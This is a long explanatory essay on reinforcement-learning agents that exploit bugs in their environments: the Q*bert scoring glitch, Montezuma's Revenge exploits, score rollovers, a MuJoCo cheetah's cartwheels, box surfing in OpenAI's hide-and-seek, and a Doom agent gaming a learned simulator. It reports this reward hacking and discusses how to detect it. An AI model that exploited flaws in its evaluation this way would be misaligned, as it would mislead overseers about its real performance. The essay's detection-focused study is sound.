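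The pause appears to be essential. According to Atari Compendium, without it a red Coily appears and the round ends normally, both on a real cartridge and in an emulator. This probably explains the 22 failed rollouts, since a different opening wait could easily disrupt the timing of everything after it.

The best available explanation comes from another AtariAge thread (LS650, 2018), where in July 2020 a poster called ChildOfCv examined how the game stores its data. A countdown timer controls the bonus at the end of a round, and its value is stored in memory directly after a list of horizontal positions, one for each row of the pyramid below the top. Coily counts down through numbered animation states, choosing his next square at state 7 and moving at state 0. When a round ends, the game freezes him by setting his state to 32. If he has already chosen a square by then, he passes state 7 again,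 chooses a second time, and ends up two squares away.

In the agent's sequence, Q\*bert completed the round in the bottom row with Coily just above him. A double move would put Coily one row below the pyramid. The game would then keep overwriting the timer with his horizontal position, so the timer would never reach zero and the game would never move on from the round. ChildOfCv called this "just theory" and had not checked it against the memory of a running game. The theory fits the agent's aimless hopping, since the points would come from the bonus and not from the hops.

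Human players may have seen the bug before. Lehman and colleagues write that even the original developers didn't know of it after decades of play, but add that those developers had made a different version. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade game, said in the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right", but also that he was not familiar with the Atari code, so his surprise is weak evidence that the bug was unknown. In mckafka99's thread, a player called FujiSkunk recalled triggering the same bug repeatedly years earlier, always with Coily on the board, by moving the joystick while the game was counting out the bonus. FujiSkunk usually died before exploiting it and never noticed the extra points. FujiSkunk posted this memory after reading the news, so it may be wrong. If it is right, human players had found the bug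 without realising that it gave extra points, which an algorithm that records every score would detect.

### Bugs in Montezuma's Revenge

Other Atari agents have found bugs, and researchers have excluded the resulting scores from their averages. In Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that many algorithms score almost nothing. *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018) describes a reinforcement-learning method that also learns from recordings of expert play. In some evaluation rollouts, its policies exploited an unreported bug, occasionally scoring more than 100,000 points and once 804,900. A representative policy averaged 27,052 points over 100 evaluations, excluding rollouts that used the bug. Replacing one ordinary rollout with the 804,900-point one would have raised that average to about 34,800.

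Excluding those rollouts gives a fairer picture of how well the agent plays. The Q\*bert average includes such rollouts, so it mixes bad play with a glitch. Neither number alone shows how often the bug occurred. It is also unclear whether this bug was new. In March 2018, months before that paper appeared, a player in mckafka99's thread mentioned a known score glitch in the game's treasure room, which may be the same one.

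Researchers were still finding new bugs in the game eight years later. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports one in a room with a torch and a rolling skull. If the agent jumps left from a rope and touches the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and gives a reward. To fix this, a detector runs whenever the agent receives a positive reward. It checks a small patch of the screen to identify the room, and it also checks a second visual condition. If both match, it flags the reward as an exploit and ends that line of exploration.

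### Score counters that roll over

Some errors in Atari games lower an agent's reported return, so that a very good agent appears to fail. The research software computes the reward from changes in the game's score. In several games the score counter returns to zero after 999,999, and the software records this as a reward of about minus one million. The reported return is then the true score minus one million for each rollover.

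Toromanoff and colleagues ran into this in Asterix. Their agent's scores rose to a million and then suddenly dropped to random values between zero and a million, even though the agent was playing almost perfectly and finishing the game many times before it died. They saw the same pattern in the published Asterix scores of two earlier systems, Ape-X and Rainbow, and found it in Video Pinball and Defender too. The fault can reverse comparisons between agents. An agent that really scores 2.3 million would be recorded as scoring 300,000, and a weaker one that dies at 900,000 would appear three times as good.

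How much a score rollover harms learning depends on the algorithm. Toromanoff and colleagues limited every training reward to between −1 and 1, a common practice in Atari work, so their agent would have registered a rollover as a loss of one point and could carry on learning. The Freiburg evolution strategy ranks mutants by their raw scores, so a mutant that reached 1.05 million would be recorded as scoring 50,000 and rank below one that stopped at 900,000. Selection would therefore favour networks that stayed below a million.

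Q\*bert's score rolls over at 100,000, according to Atari Compendium. The research software reported scores almost ten times as high, so it must have corrected for the rollover or read digits that don't appear on the screen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute the ceiling of nearly a million to their limit on the length of a rollout.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, had to handle the score rollover in Montezuma's Revenge, which happens at one million points. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, remembers promising positions in the game, returns to them and explores from there. They patched the software so that a rollover no longer counted as a loss, and their policies then averaged 1,731,645 points, against a human record of 1.2 million. Without the patch, that score would have appeared as 731,645, below the record. When they also removed the time limit,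 one agent often passed 40 million points, or 40 rollovers, in the equivalent of 58 hours of play.

A rollover is much easier to detect than the Q\*bert bug. Toromanoff and colleagues found that none of the 61 games they tested gives a genuine reward below −1,000, so they advise researchers to track large negative rewards and ignore them, as they are most probably rollovers. This works without knowing in advance which games have rollovers. A similar limit on large positive rewards would probably have missed the Q\*bert bug, which gave only about 39 points per step, because luring Coily off the pyramid legitimately earns 500.

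Toromanoff and colleagues' fix for frozen games would not have caught the Q*bert bug either. In BattleZone, and less often in Yar's Revenge, an emulator bug left the agent in a game that never ended and gave no reward, even after 20 hours of random actions. To handle this, they recommend stopping any rollout that goes five minutes without a reward and otherwise letting games run for up to 100 hours. The blinking platforms in Q*bert keep giving points, so under those rules an agent that had found the bug could go on collecting them for as long as it avoided ending the round.

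## A simulated cheetah that exploited errors in the MuJoCo physics engine

In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang, Rajan and colleagues used search algorithms to choose the training settings for a reinforcement-learning agent that experts had tuned by hand. Some of the resulting agents exploited errors in the MuJoCo physics engine, making a simulated cheetah turn cartwheels instead of running. It went so fast that the simulator crashed.

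The task was HalfCheetah, a standard test that runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine popular in robotics research. The robot is a two-legged cheetah with six motorised joints, and it can move and tip over only within a vertical plane. A rollout lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds. The reward at each step is the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort. The return is the total reward over a rollout, so a return of 10,000 means an average speed of about 10 metres per second.

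### How the agent plans

The agent, called PETS, learns to predict how the robot's body will move and plans with those predictions. It uses a group of neural networks, each of which takes the current state and a proposed action and returns a range of likely next states. The networks' predictions tend to differ where they have seen little data, so the amount they differ measures how uncertain a prediction is.

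With the hand-tuned settings, PETS chooses an action by drawing 500 random sequences of 30 actions and using the model to estimate the return of each. It keeps the best 50, draws new sequences that resemble them, and does this for five rounds. The robot carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, and PETS plans again from the next state. After every rollout, PETS adds the new data to its dataset and retrains the networks.

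The score comes from MuJoCo, not the learned model, so a plan that works only because of a prediction error gets no extra reward. But an error in MuJoCo itself shows up in the recorded data, and the networks learn it as if it were ordinary physics.

### The search for better settings

PETS has many hyperparameters, the settings that researchers normally choose before training starts. Zhang and colleagues tuned three for training the model, such as how fast the networks learn, and five for the planner, such as how many steps it looks ahead. They usually tuned one group at a time and left the other at the published hand-tuned values. They compared four search methods, giving each about 12,000 rollouts per experiment on HalfCheetah, 40 times as many as one full training run.

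Random search trained 40 agents, each with a random combination of settings, for 300 rollouts. Hyperband, a method that saves computation by stopping weak agents early, trained agents for 33 rollouts, continued the best third to 100, and the best third of those to 300.

Population-based training (PBT) trained agents in parallel and changed their settings during training. Every five rollouts, it replaced the worst 20 percent of agents with copies of agents from the best 20 percent, usually with slightly altered settings. The researchers also tried a version with backtracking, which saved the best agents so far and periodically replaced poor performers with them.

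### Cartwheels

The researchers expected an agent to learn first to move in the right direction, then to walk, and finally to run. Some agents went on to develop a rolling gait. In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (2021), Lambert, Zhang and two other members of the team explain that an agent can turn a stumble into a cartwheel, then chain cartwheels together to move much faster than it could by running.

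When PBT tuned the model-training settings, its five best agents reached an average return of around 50,000, which corresponds to a speed of roughly 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres per hour. Zhang and colleagues report that tuning improved final returns on HalfCheetah about tenfold over the hand-tuned settings. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the gain was a factor of 1.5 to 2, and on simpler tasks it was often small. Most of the tenfold gain probably came from rolling, so it is a poor measure of how much tuning improves running.

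The exploit appeared in only some runs. When the researchers tuned only the planner, most agents from random search and from PBT with backtracking finished with scores around 10,000. Ordinary PBT did much better because a few of its agents learned to roll. When they tuned the model-training settings, most combinations that random search or Hyperband tried scored close to zero, but the best agents rolled. The plot comparing the four methods in that experiment is labeled "Simulation Broken" in four places, which suggests that every method eventually reached the exploit there.

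Backtracking seems to have blocked the exploit in the planner experiment by accident. The researchers had added it to prevent drops in performance, but an agent has to fall over before it can learn to roll, and a falling agent scores badly. The method kept replacing falling agents with good runners, so the whole population learned to run fast and none learned to roll, even though rolling scores much higher.

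The crashes made the exploit hard to miss. Lambert and colleagues give an example of MuJoCo's warning, which reported an infinite or otherwise unusable value at "DOF 0", the cheetah's forward movement, after about 40 seconds of simulated time. They also released a video of the rolling gait. They don't say in either account whether they noticed the crashes or the cartwheels first. An agent that rolled at 20 metres per second without crashing would not have triggered this warning.

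### What the curves show before the jump

Zhang and colleagues plotted the average return of the five best agents at each point in training, which blurs individual discoveries. One agent that went from running, with a return of 10,000, to rolling, with a return of 50,000, would raise the curve by only 8,000. The researchers also stopped drawing a curve once a third of the agents had crashed, so the plots don't show later training.

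PBT could have spread the exploit quickly. PBT replaces eight agents at a time with copies drawn evenly from the top eight. If one of 40 agents learned to roll and every copy kept the skill, the expected number of rollers would double each round from 1 to 8, then rise by eight per round until all 40 rolled. That would take seven rounds, or 35 of each agent's 300 rollouts. The exploit must have spread more slowly in the planner experiment, where only a few agents rolled.

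In the main experiments, PBT copied an agent's recorded data along with its networks and settings. When Zhang and colleagues left the data out, the score of the top agents fell by 75 percent in the model-training experiment and by 25 percent in the planner experiment. A 75 percent drop from 50,000 leaves 12,500, not far above what a good runner scores. One likely explanation is that a copied agent's retrained model can't predict how a roll works without the records of earlier cartwheels.

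Early scores were a poor guide to later ones. The ranking of agents after 33 rollouts barely matched their ranking after 300 for the model-training settings (a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match), and matched it somewhat better for the planner settings (0.54). Both figures come from only six agents, so neither is reliable. In a separate test, the researchers trained 40 agents that differed only in how far ahead they planned. Those that planned less far ahead did better for the first ten rollouts but never learned the faster gaits, so ranking the agents by their early scores would have favored the wrong ones.

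The learned model's prediction error might have been a better signal. The researchers tested models from the best and worst agents on recordings of other agents' rollouts. The worst agents' models, trained mostly on data of the cheetah falling, made very poor predictions on the high-return recordings. This suggests that an agent's prediction error would jump when the cheetah first moved in an unfamiliar way, possibly before its return jumped. Nobody tested this, and the error might also jump when the cheetah first ran well.

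### Why speed breaks the simulation

MuJoCo advances the HalfCheetah simulation in steps of 0.01 seconds, using a more stable variant of Euler's method. That works for a robot running at ordinary speed. But a cheetah rolling at 50 metres per second, like a wheel half a metre in radius, would turn at 50 / 0.5 = 100 radians per second, or one radian (57 degrees) per step. A point on its edge could be 23 centimetres above the floor at one step and touching it at the next. Because the simulator calculates contact forces only at each step, they can be badly wrong.

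Large forces cause simulation errors even without spinning. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) compares how simulators model a box pushed across the floor. MuJoCo was accurate at low friction and moderate force, but under a strong push the box began to tumble, which a smaller time step would probably fix.

A feedback loop would explain the crashes. Faster rolling increases the forces and makes each simulation step less accurate, the resulting errors can add speed, and the reward increases with speed. In line with this, the caption to Zhang and colleagues' training curves describes a bug that lets the forward speed grow without limit. But no published test shows how much of the 50 metres per second came from numerical error and how much the motors could have produced in an accurate simulation.

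Researchers tuning by hand may have missed the exploit simply because they trained fewer agents. If 2 percent of agents learn to roll, a researcher who trains one agent has a 2 percent chance of seeing it, but a search that trains 40 has a 55 percent chance. The search also selects agents only by their recent returns, which favours rolling, whereas a person who watched a cheetah fall over repeatedly might well have abandoned those settings. Lambert and colleagues add that computers have their largest advantage over people where the best solution is unintuitive. They also note that years of competition on MuJoCo tasks had brought scores close to the limit of realistic behaviour, so almost any large improvement left was likely to be unrealistic.

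### Telling an exploit from fast running

Real objects roll, so rolling is not a physics error. The reward was for speed, with no requirement to use the legs. The cheetah's designers also did not include a rule ending the rollout when the robot falls. Dharna and colleagues report that when Sumeet Batra's team removed such a rule from a humanoid robot while searching for varied gaits, the robot fell over at once and learned to glide along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. The cheetah case therefore combines an unintended gait with a simulator that fails at the speeds the gait reaches.

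A speed limit would have been the easiest check. Real cheetahs reach about 30 metres per second, so a return above 30,000 should have prompted someone to look at the video. The torso's angle would have revealed the cartwheels, because it keeps growing past 360 degrees when the robot rolls. The agent already receives this angle as an observation, but it doesn't show whether the physics is wrong.

An energy check does test the physics, whatever the gait. The floor doesn't move, so it can't supply energy, and over a long stretch the robot's energy can't grow by more than the work its motors do:

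E(end) − E(start) ≤ Σ τωh

Here E is the robot's total energy, including any stored in its joint springs, τ is a joint's torque, ω is the speed at which the joint turns, h is the time step, and the sum runs over all joints and steps. A clear violation means the simulator has created energy. Even without a violation, an error could help the robot, for example by removing friction.

Another check is to run the same agent with a smaller time step. At 0.001 seconds, the rolling cheetah in the example would turn 5.7 degrees per step instead of 57. If its speed dropped sharply, the speed probably depended on numerical error. If it kept rolling as fast, the gait would be strange but physically consistent. The agent should still choose a new action every 0.05 seconds, or the test would change the task as well as the physics.

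Failure under small disturbances is weaker evidence of an exploit. In *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) trained agents to withstand an attacker who slightly falsifies what they observe. An ordinary HalfCheetah agent scored 5,794 without interference, but 1,491 and −27 under two kinds of attack. One of their robust agents scored 5,538 undisturbed and about 5,000 under each attack. In a short appendix titled "Subjective analysis", Belaire and colleagues compared video frames and judged the ordinary agent's gait, which used only the back leg, "more of an exploitation of the MuJoCo physics engine than a realistic behavior".

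The numbers don't establish this judgement, though it may be right. The attacks changed the observations, not the physics, so they measured how fragile a policy was. In the same study, an ordinary agent playing Atari Pong fell from a perfect 21 to −20 under attack, and Pong has no such physics to exploit. An average of 5.8 metres per second would also fall within any reasonable speed limit. Rerunning the gait with a smaller time step would have been a more direct test.

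### Newer simulators

Many robotics researchers now train on graphics processors (GPUs), which run thousands of copies of a simulation at once. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that this can make training 100 to 1,000 times faster, enough to teach a four-legged robot to walk in minutes. Running so many copies also gives agents far more chances to find flaws in the simulator. The survey warns that reinforcement learning can favour policies that exploit overlapping objects, false impulses or contacts that stick when they should slide. It recommends replaying a sample of successful rollouts with a smaller time step or slightly altered contacts, and discarding behaviour that stops working.

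*Booster Gym* (2025), a training framework for humanoid robots, takes a related precaution. It trains policies in a fast GPU simulator whose engine, PhysX, estimates contact forces less accurately, and evaluates them in other simulators. A policy that depends on one engine's errors is likely to fail in another.

Case reports with training curves seem to be rarer than warnings, but *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the errors can be in simulations of robots placing objects in containers. In one PhysX rollout, a robot released a can inside a basket, and the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within one 4-millisecond step, although no part of the robot was touching it. The engine had falsely detected an overlap between the can and the thin basket wall and pushed them apart. The team traced such false overlaps to a fixed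 threshold in the collision code, and lowering it nearly eliminated them.

These policies were not training on the flaw, and it usually made them fail. But in 19 successful rollouts by one policy, the simulator also threw an object, and sometimes the can landed back in the basket. An agent trained on the success score in that simulator would have been rewarded for those accidents too.

Zhou and colleagues' detector could help catch learned exploits. It flags an object that speeds up sharply at a contact when neither gravity nor the robot's own movement explains it, then replays the same rollout with one simulation setting changed. In one simulator, it adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computation to each 4-millisecond step, so checking a sample of rollouts would be more practical than monitoring all of training. It would also need adapting for the cheetah, since it detects objects that move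 without the robot's help, and in HalfCheetah the robot itself speeds up.

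## Physics exploits in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game

A team at OpenAI also used MuJoCo to simulate the arena where it trained agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents found several flaws in the simulation, and they learned to exploit one of them, by riding on top of boxes, long after the researchers thought the last new strategy had appeared. The cheetah's return measured its speed, but the hide-and-seek teams trained against each other for opposite rewards, so a team's score could rise because it had improved, because its opponents had got worse, or because an agent had found a bug.

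In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) tested whether competition alone would lead agents to use objects as tools. An autocurriculum is a series of challenges that agents create for each other, as each new strategy from one team gives the other a new problem.

### The game and its rewards

Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* describes teams of one to three agents and games of 240 moves. The arena held ramps and boxes, and some boxes were long enough to serve as walls. An agent could push itself across the floor, turn, grip an object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers had to stay still for the first 96 moves, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

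For each of the remaining 144 moves, every hider received +1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise. Every seeker received the opposite. Nothing rewarded an agent for touching an object. If the hiders were all out of sight for a fraction f of the 144 moves, then

hider's return = 144(2f − 1)

seeker's return = −144(2f − 1)

The hiders' and seekers' returns add up to zero, apart from a penalty for leaving the play area. An agent can score at most 144, even with an exploit.

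The agents played nearly 500 million games within five days, about 4,000 at a time, according to Bowen Baker, the project's lead researcher (Benson, *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*).

### Six strategies in order

Baker and colleagues divide the training into six stages, each named after the strategy that appeared in it. The counts below are approximate totals since the start of training. The last count comes from Quanta Magazine and the others from the paper.

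| Strategy | Team | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building forts out of boxes and walls | Hiders | 25 million |
| Using ramps to get over the fort walls | Seekers | 100 million |
| Moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them | Hiders | 110 million |
| Surfing on boxes | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking every box before building a fort | Hiders | 458 million |

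Other accounts give slightly different numbers. Quanta Magazine reports that surfing appeared after almost 390 million games. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* reports that ramp use appeared after 75 million and the defence against it after around 85 million, apparently because Engadget read the paper's "another 75 million" as a total.

The 270 million games between the ramp defence and surfing are the closest thing to a plateau in this case. Baker and colleagues write that they first believed the ramp defence to be the final stage, since it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. They report that their standard set-up produced the first four strategies, up to and including the ramp defence, in 132.3 million games and 34 hours, or about 1,080 games per second. At that speed, the seekers then went almost three days without a new strategy.

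### Running away with a wall

The early game had an endless floor, and some hiders ran away across it forever, holding a wall behind them. They needed the wall because a seeker could probably have kept a distant hider in view on an empty floor.

Accounts differ on how common this was. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way. According to OpenAI's video caption, which the technology site Packt Hub paraphrases, the hiders take a box and run only "in rare cases", if nothing penalises them for leaving the play area. Both could be true if few training runs discovered the trick but the seekers could never beat it in those that did. The trick would then be especially damaging to this project, because seekers who lose every game whatever they do get no signal about which actions are better, and the competition that was supposed to drive learning stops.

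Besides walling in the arena, the team penalized agents 10 points for going too far outside it. The penalty must apply on every move an agent spends outside, because a single loss of 10 would not deter an agent that could earn up to 144 points by hiding there undisturbed. A penalty on every move turns the +1 for being hidden into −9.

Hiders sometimes learned a milder version of this even in the bounded game. When Baker and colleagues varied the arena less from one game to the next, some hiders never learned to build forts and instead ran around using boxes as moving shields. In a bounded arena, this is an ordinary tactic that a good seeker can beat. Carrying a box as a shield is therefore an exploit only when the arena has no boundary, much as the StarCraft agents' retreat mattered only because of what lay beyond their boundary.

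### Ramps pushed through the wall

Hiders also found a way to remove ramps permanently. According to Dharna and colleagues, a hider could push a ramp into a corner of the play space at just the right angle and force it through the wall, where no seeker could reach it. OpenAI attributes this to MuJoCo's contact physics in a caption. The likely cause is the force that separates overlapping objects, which can push a ramp out the far side of a wall if the ramp's sharp edge gets far enough in.

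Seekers had their own contact exploit. According to Packt Hub's summary of the captions, a seeker that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle could launch itself upward. No account gives the height or frequency of these launches.

The paper doesn't list either trick among the six stages, and it doesn't report when they appeared or whether anyone fixed them. But the hiders can't have usually pushed the ramps out of the arena in the runs that led to surfing. According to Quanta Magazine, the boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, so removing every ramp would have kept the seekers from ever getting on top of a box. That would have been a better defence than locking the ramps, yet the hiders in those runs settled on locking. Perhaps they couldn't hit the right angle reliably, or locking already worked so well that there was little left to gain.

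Both tricks would be hard to spot in the scores. A seeker launched over a fort wall earns the same reward as one that climbs over from a ramp, and a ramp outside the arena protects the hiders just as a locked one does. But the simulator tracks every object's position, so a check for ramps outside the walls would have caught the ramp removal the first time it happened, without a threshold or any knowledge of how the ramp got there. A check on how high seekers rise above the nearest ramp would catch the launches in much the same way.

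### Surfing on boxes

To surf on a box, a seeker drags an unlocked box to the edge of the arena, where the hiders have left a locked ramp. It climbs the ramp, steps onto the box, grips it, and pushes itself towards the hiders' fort. The box slides with it, and the seeker is high enough to see over the walls.

A person standing on a box can't travel like this, for the same reason that Sims's creatures should not have got anywhere by hitting themselves with paddles. The hide-and-seek agents can, because the program applies a force directly to their bodies, whether or not they are touching the floor. If F is that force, m the agent's mass and M the mass of the box, then an agent gripping the box beneath it accelerates at

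(F − friction under the box) / (m + M)

as if an invisible hand were pulling both along. Nothing pushes back, so the pair gains momentum from nowhere.

Unlike Sims's program, MuJoCo was calculating correctly. Dharna and colleagues call surfing a bug in the physics simulator, but the OpenAI caption they quote attributes it to the agents' "actuation mechanism", the way they move, which the OpenAI team designed. This affects which tests would find the flaw. Surfing would persist with a smaller time step, and it would pass an energy check because the work done by the force F accounts for all the energy the box gains. It would fail a momentum check, but so would any ordinary step on the floor, because the agents always move by this unphysical force, which is harmless unless they are standing on something they can grip.

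Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team "were not expecting" box surfing. In their discussion, Baker and colleagues list it, along with the runaway hiders, as an example of agents exploiting small inaccuracies in the environment, but they also count it as the fifth of the agents' six strategies. They might have fixed it by letting agents push themselves only when they touched the floor, but they left it in, and the hiders learned to lock all the boxes during the preparation time.

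The hiders took roughly 70 to 80 million games to learn to lock every box, against about 10 million to learn their defense against ramps. Locking every box is more work than moving and locking the ramps, and the hiders also have to build a fort in the same 96 moves. Once they had learned to do it, surfing no longer helped the seekers. A researcher who watched only the final agents would have seen hiders locking boxes they didn't need, and might never have learned why. In the earlier cases, a video of the finished policy was the most reliable way to find an exploit, but here the hiders' defense could make the seekers stop using the exploit before anyone saw it.

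### Why the reward curve does not help

A team's average return depends only on f, the share of scored moves in which the hiders stay out of sight, and f depends on how both teams play. Two teams of beginners and two teams of experts can both produce f = 0.5 and a return of zero. OpenAI says in its post on the project that reward can't be used to tell whether agents are improving evenly or have stagnated. Flat reward curves in the three days before surfing would have been consistent with either.

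An exploit's effect on the curve follows from the formula. Suppose hiders normally stay out of sight for 80 percent of the scored moves, for an average return of 86, and a successful surfer cuts this to 30 percent, for an average return of −58. The seekers' average return is the hiders' with the sign reversed.

| Share of games with a successful surfer | Hiders' average return | Seekers' average return |
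|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | −86 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86 | −86 |
| 1 in 100 | 85 | −85 |
| 1 in 10 | 72 | −72 |
| 1 in 2 | 14 | −14 |

When the hiders learn to lock the boxes, average rewards return to about where they started. The exploit leaves a temporary dip in the hiders' reward curve and a matching bump in the seekers'. Ramp use, the kind of tool use the researchers hoped for, left the same pattern, so the shape of the curves doesn't distinguish it from the exploit.

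Logging the highest return in each batch would have exposed the Q\*bert bug, but it would not reveal exploits here. A seeker can reach the maximum return of 144 without an exploit if it catches a lone hider in the open at the start and the hider never escapes.

Even a legitimate new skill doesn't always change a team's reward, as Baker and colleagues note in a footnote. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to build forts, probably because teams of one or two hiders often didn't have time to finish a secure one.

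Testing current seekers against hiders saved from earlier in the run can isolate the seekers' progress. Because the opponents are fixed, any rise in the seekers' return must come from the seekers. Ratings such as Elo, which is used to rank chess players, work on a similar principle. But OpenAI notes that a better rating against old versions doesn't show whether the agents have learned something new or improved an old skill. A better rating also wouldn't distinguish an exploit from a strategy.

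### What the boxes and ramps recorded

Because the reward gave so little information, Baker and colleagues also tracked what happened to the objects. For each game they recorded the longest distances that any box and any ramp moved, both during the preparation time and over the whole game. They also counted how many boxes and ramps were locked at the end of each period. These measurements track the stages well in some places. For example, when the hiders began building forts, they moved and locked boxes much more during the preparation time.

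Surfing was less visible in the statistics. Baker and colleagues report a slight increase in box movement as the seekers learned to surf. The increase is a sign that the exploit was spreading, and they don't claim that it came before surfing began. The number of locked boxes rose even later, because the hiders had no reason to lock every box until the seekers were already surfing.

Surfing probably shows up only faintly in part because the researchers recorded just the largest movement of any box in each game, and by this stage hiders were already dragging boxes to build forts. If a hider drags one box 8 metres and a seeker then surfs 6 metres on another, the recorded maximum is still 8. If the seeker surfs 10 metres, the maximum rises by 2, and if that happens in one game out of a hundred, the average rises by 2 centimetres. A log of how far *seekers* moved boxes after the preparation time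 would have been much more sensitive, because it would have excluded the hiders' building.

Even that might have given little warning, because seekers drag boxes to the ramps in order to surf, and the habit wouldn't spread until surfing earned them reward. Before then, a seeker would end up on a box only by accident. The most direct measure would be the number of games in which a seeker is off the floor and gripping a moving box. The simulator has all the information needed to count these games, and the count would have shown any accidental rides during the 270 million quiet games. But this is a trigger rate, so someone would have had to imagine surfing before measuring it. Baker and colleagues don't report looking back for early rides.

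Surfing was possible in the simulator from the first game, but it gave seekers little advantage while they could push a ramp up to the fort. A rise in the number of locked ramps therefore marked the point from which seekers would have gained a lot from a new trick, though it didn't indicate what the trick would be. Surfing then took more than twice as long to appear as all the training before that point.

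OpenAI is sceptical about such statistics in general. It notes that a measure of distance moved doesn't show the direction, and that designing good measures will become harder and take more resources as environments grow. Object statistics also work best for strategies that somebody already has in mind, which is how the team could identify the ramp defence directly from the ramp counts.

### How much the timing varied

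The published curves average three training runs, with a dotted line for each run. The text gives only one game count per stage, not how far apart the three runs found surfing. The ramp defence has two figures, about 110 million games in the description of the stages and 132.3 million in the measurements of training speed. If both refer to the same kind of run, they differ by about a fifth, even for this early stage.

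Changes to the training set-up made a bigger difference, and in some cases decided whether a stage appeared at all.

OpenAI varied the batch size, the amount of experience used for each update of the policy. Runs with batches of 32,000 or more needed roughly similar numbers of games to reach the ramp defence, while runs with batches of 8,000 and 16,000 never reached it in the games allotted. Batch size is counted in sequences of ten consecutive moves by one agent, so a four-player game supplies 96 and the standard batch of 64,000 holds about 670 games' worth. The researchers don't explain why the smaller batches failed. One plausible reason is that the random error in an update shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch a quarter as large gives an update twice as noisy, which can hide the small advantage of a rare behaviour. According to the paper, the small-batch runs never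 converged, but they might have reached the defence with more games.

The agents' progress also depended on details of the training setup. During training, a second network called the value function estimated how much reward lay ahead, and these estimates were used to update the agents. It could normally see the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agent. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what the agent could see, the agents got no further than using ramps. Fewer of the six stages emerged when there were fewer random differences between games. Two seemingly minor design choices, the minimum number of long boxes and whether agents shared locks with their team-mates, could greatly increase the number of games needed for training.

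Anyone who watched one of the small-batch runs to its end would have concluded that the game had no surfing flaw. The flaw was there in every run, because it was part of how the agents moved, but the agents needed good enough training to find it. Researchers usually improve their training without rechecking the environment.

### Tests for skills nobody has thought of

Baker and colleagues propose measuring progress with small test tasks, which they call intelligence tests, that target abilities the agents might eventually acquire. They do not offer a way to predict the next stage. They retrained the hide-and-seek agents on each task and compared them with agents that started from scratch and with agents trained to seek out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did better on many of the tasks, but OpenAI says they did not learn drastically faster or end up drastically better.

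The results also show that a test can miss a skill an agent has. In the game, the agents moved objects precisely enough to build a shelter, but after a small amount of practice on the test tasks, they still couldn't use that skill there. OpenAI suspects that the networks store their skills in an entangled form that is hard to adapt. A seeker that could already surf might likewise have failed a separate test of riding on objects.

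## A Doom agent that exploited a learned simulator

In all the cases so far, people wrote the simulator, so its flaws were mistakes in code or design. A simulator can also be a neural network that has learned to imitate a game from recordings, and its flaws are then wrong predictions. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside such a network. In early experiments, the agent learned to stop the simulated monsters from firing, which doesn't work in the real game.

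The game was Take Cover, a level of VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent can step left, step right or stand still. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved when the agent averages 750 over 100 games.

The cheetah's planner also used learned predictions, but its score came from MuJoCo. The Doom agent's score came from the learned simulator, so a wrong prediction could earn reward directly.

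### Compressor, predictor and controller

The compressor is a network that reduces each video frame to 64 numbers, from which it can roughly redraw the frame. The predictor takes those numbers and the agent's action and estimates what the next 64 numbers could be, along with the chance that the agent dies. It is a recurrent network, so it keeps an internal memory, called its hidden state, and updates it at every step.

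The controller multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the total determines whether the agent goes left, goes right or stays put. It has only 1,088 weights, 64 for the current frame and 1,024 for the predictor's hidden state. The predictor has about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, and the compressor has about 4.4 million.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of an agent moving at random and used them to train the compressor and then the predictor. They could then train the controller without running Doom. The predictor drew a next state from its own estimates, the controller chose an action, and the predictor continued from there. A rollout ended when the predicted chance of death passed 50 percent or the time ran out.

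They evolved the controller with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). In each generation, 64 controllers played 16 rollouts each, and a controller's fitness was its average score. The strategy that found the Q\*bert bug added noise of the same size to every number in its network. CMA-ES instead adjusts its mutations based on which ones succeed. If successful mutants tend to raise one weight while lowering another, it tries more mutants that do both. To do this, it tracks how every pair of weights varies together. That takes 592,416 numbers for 1,088 weights but more than a trillion for a network the size of the Q\*bert agent's, which is a good reason to keep the controller small.

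### Monsters that never fired

In some rollouts of the early experiments, the agent moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all. If a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it vanish.

The predictor had learned imperfectly which states tend to follow which, and it couldn't keep track of the number of monsters. It was also trained on recordings of random play, which lasts about 210 steps on average, so few recordings can have shown steady, purposeful movement or the later part of a long game. A controller under selection soon reaches situations that the recordings don't cover, where the predictions are least reliable.

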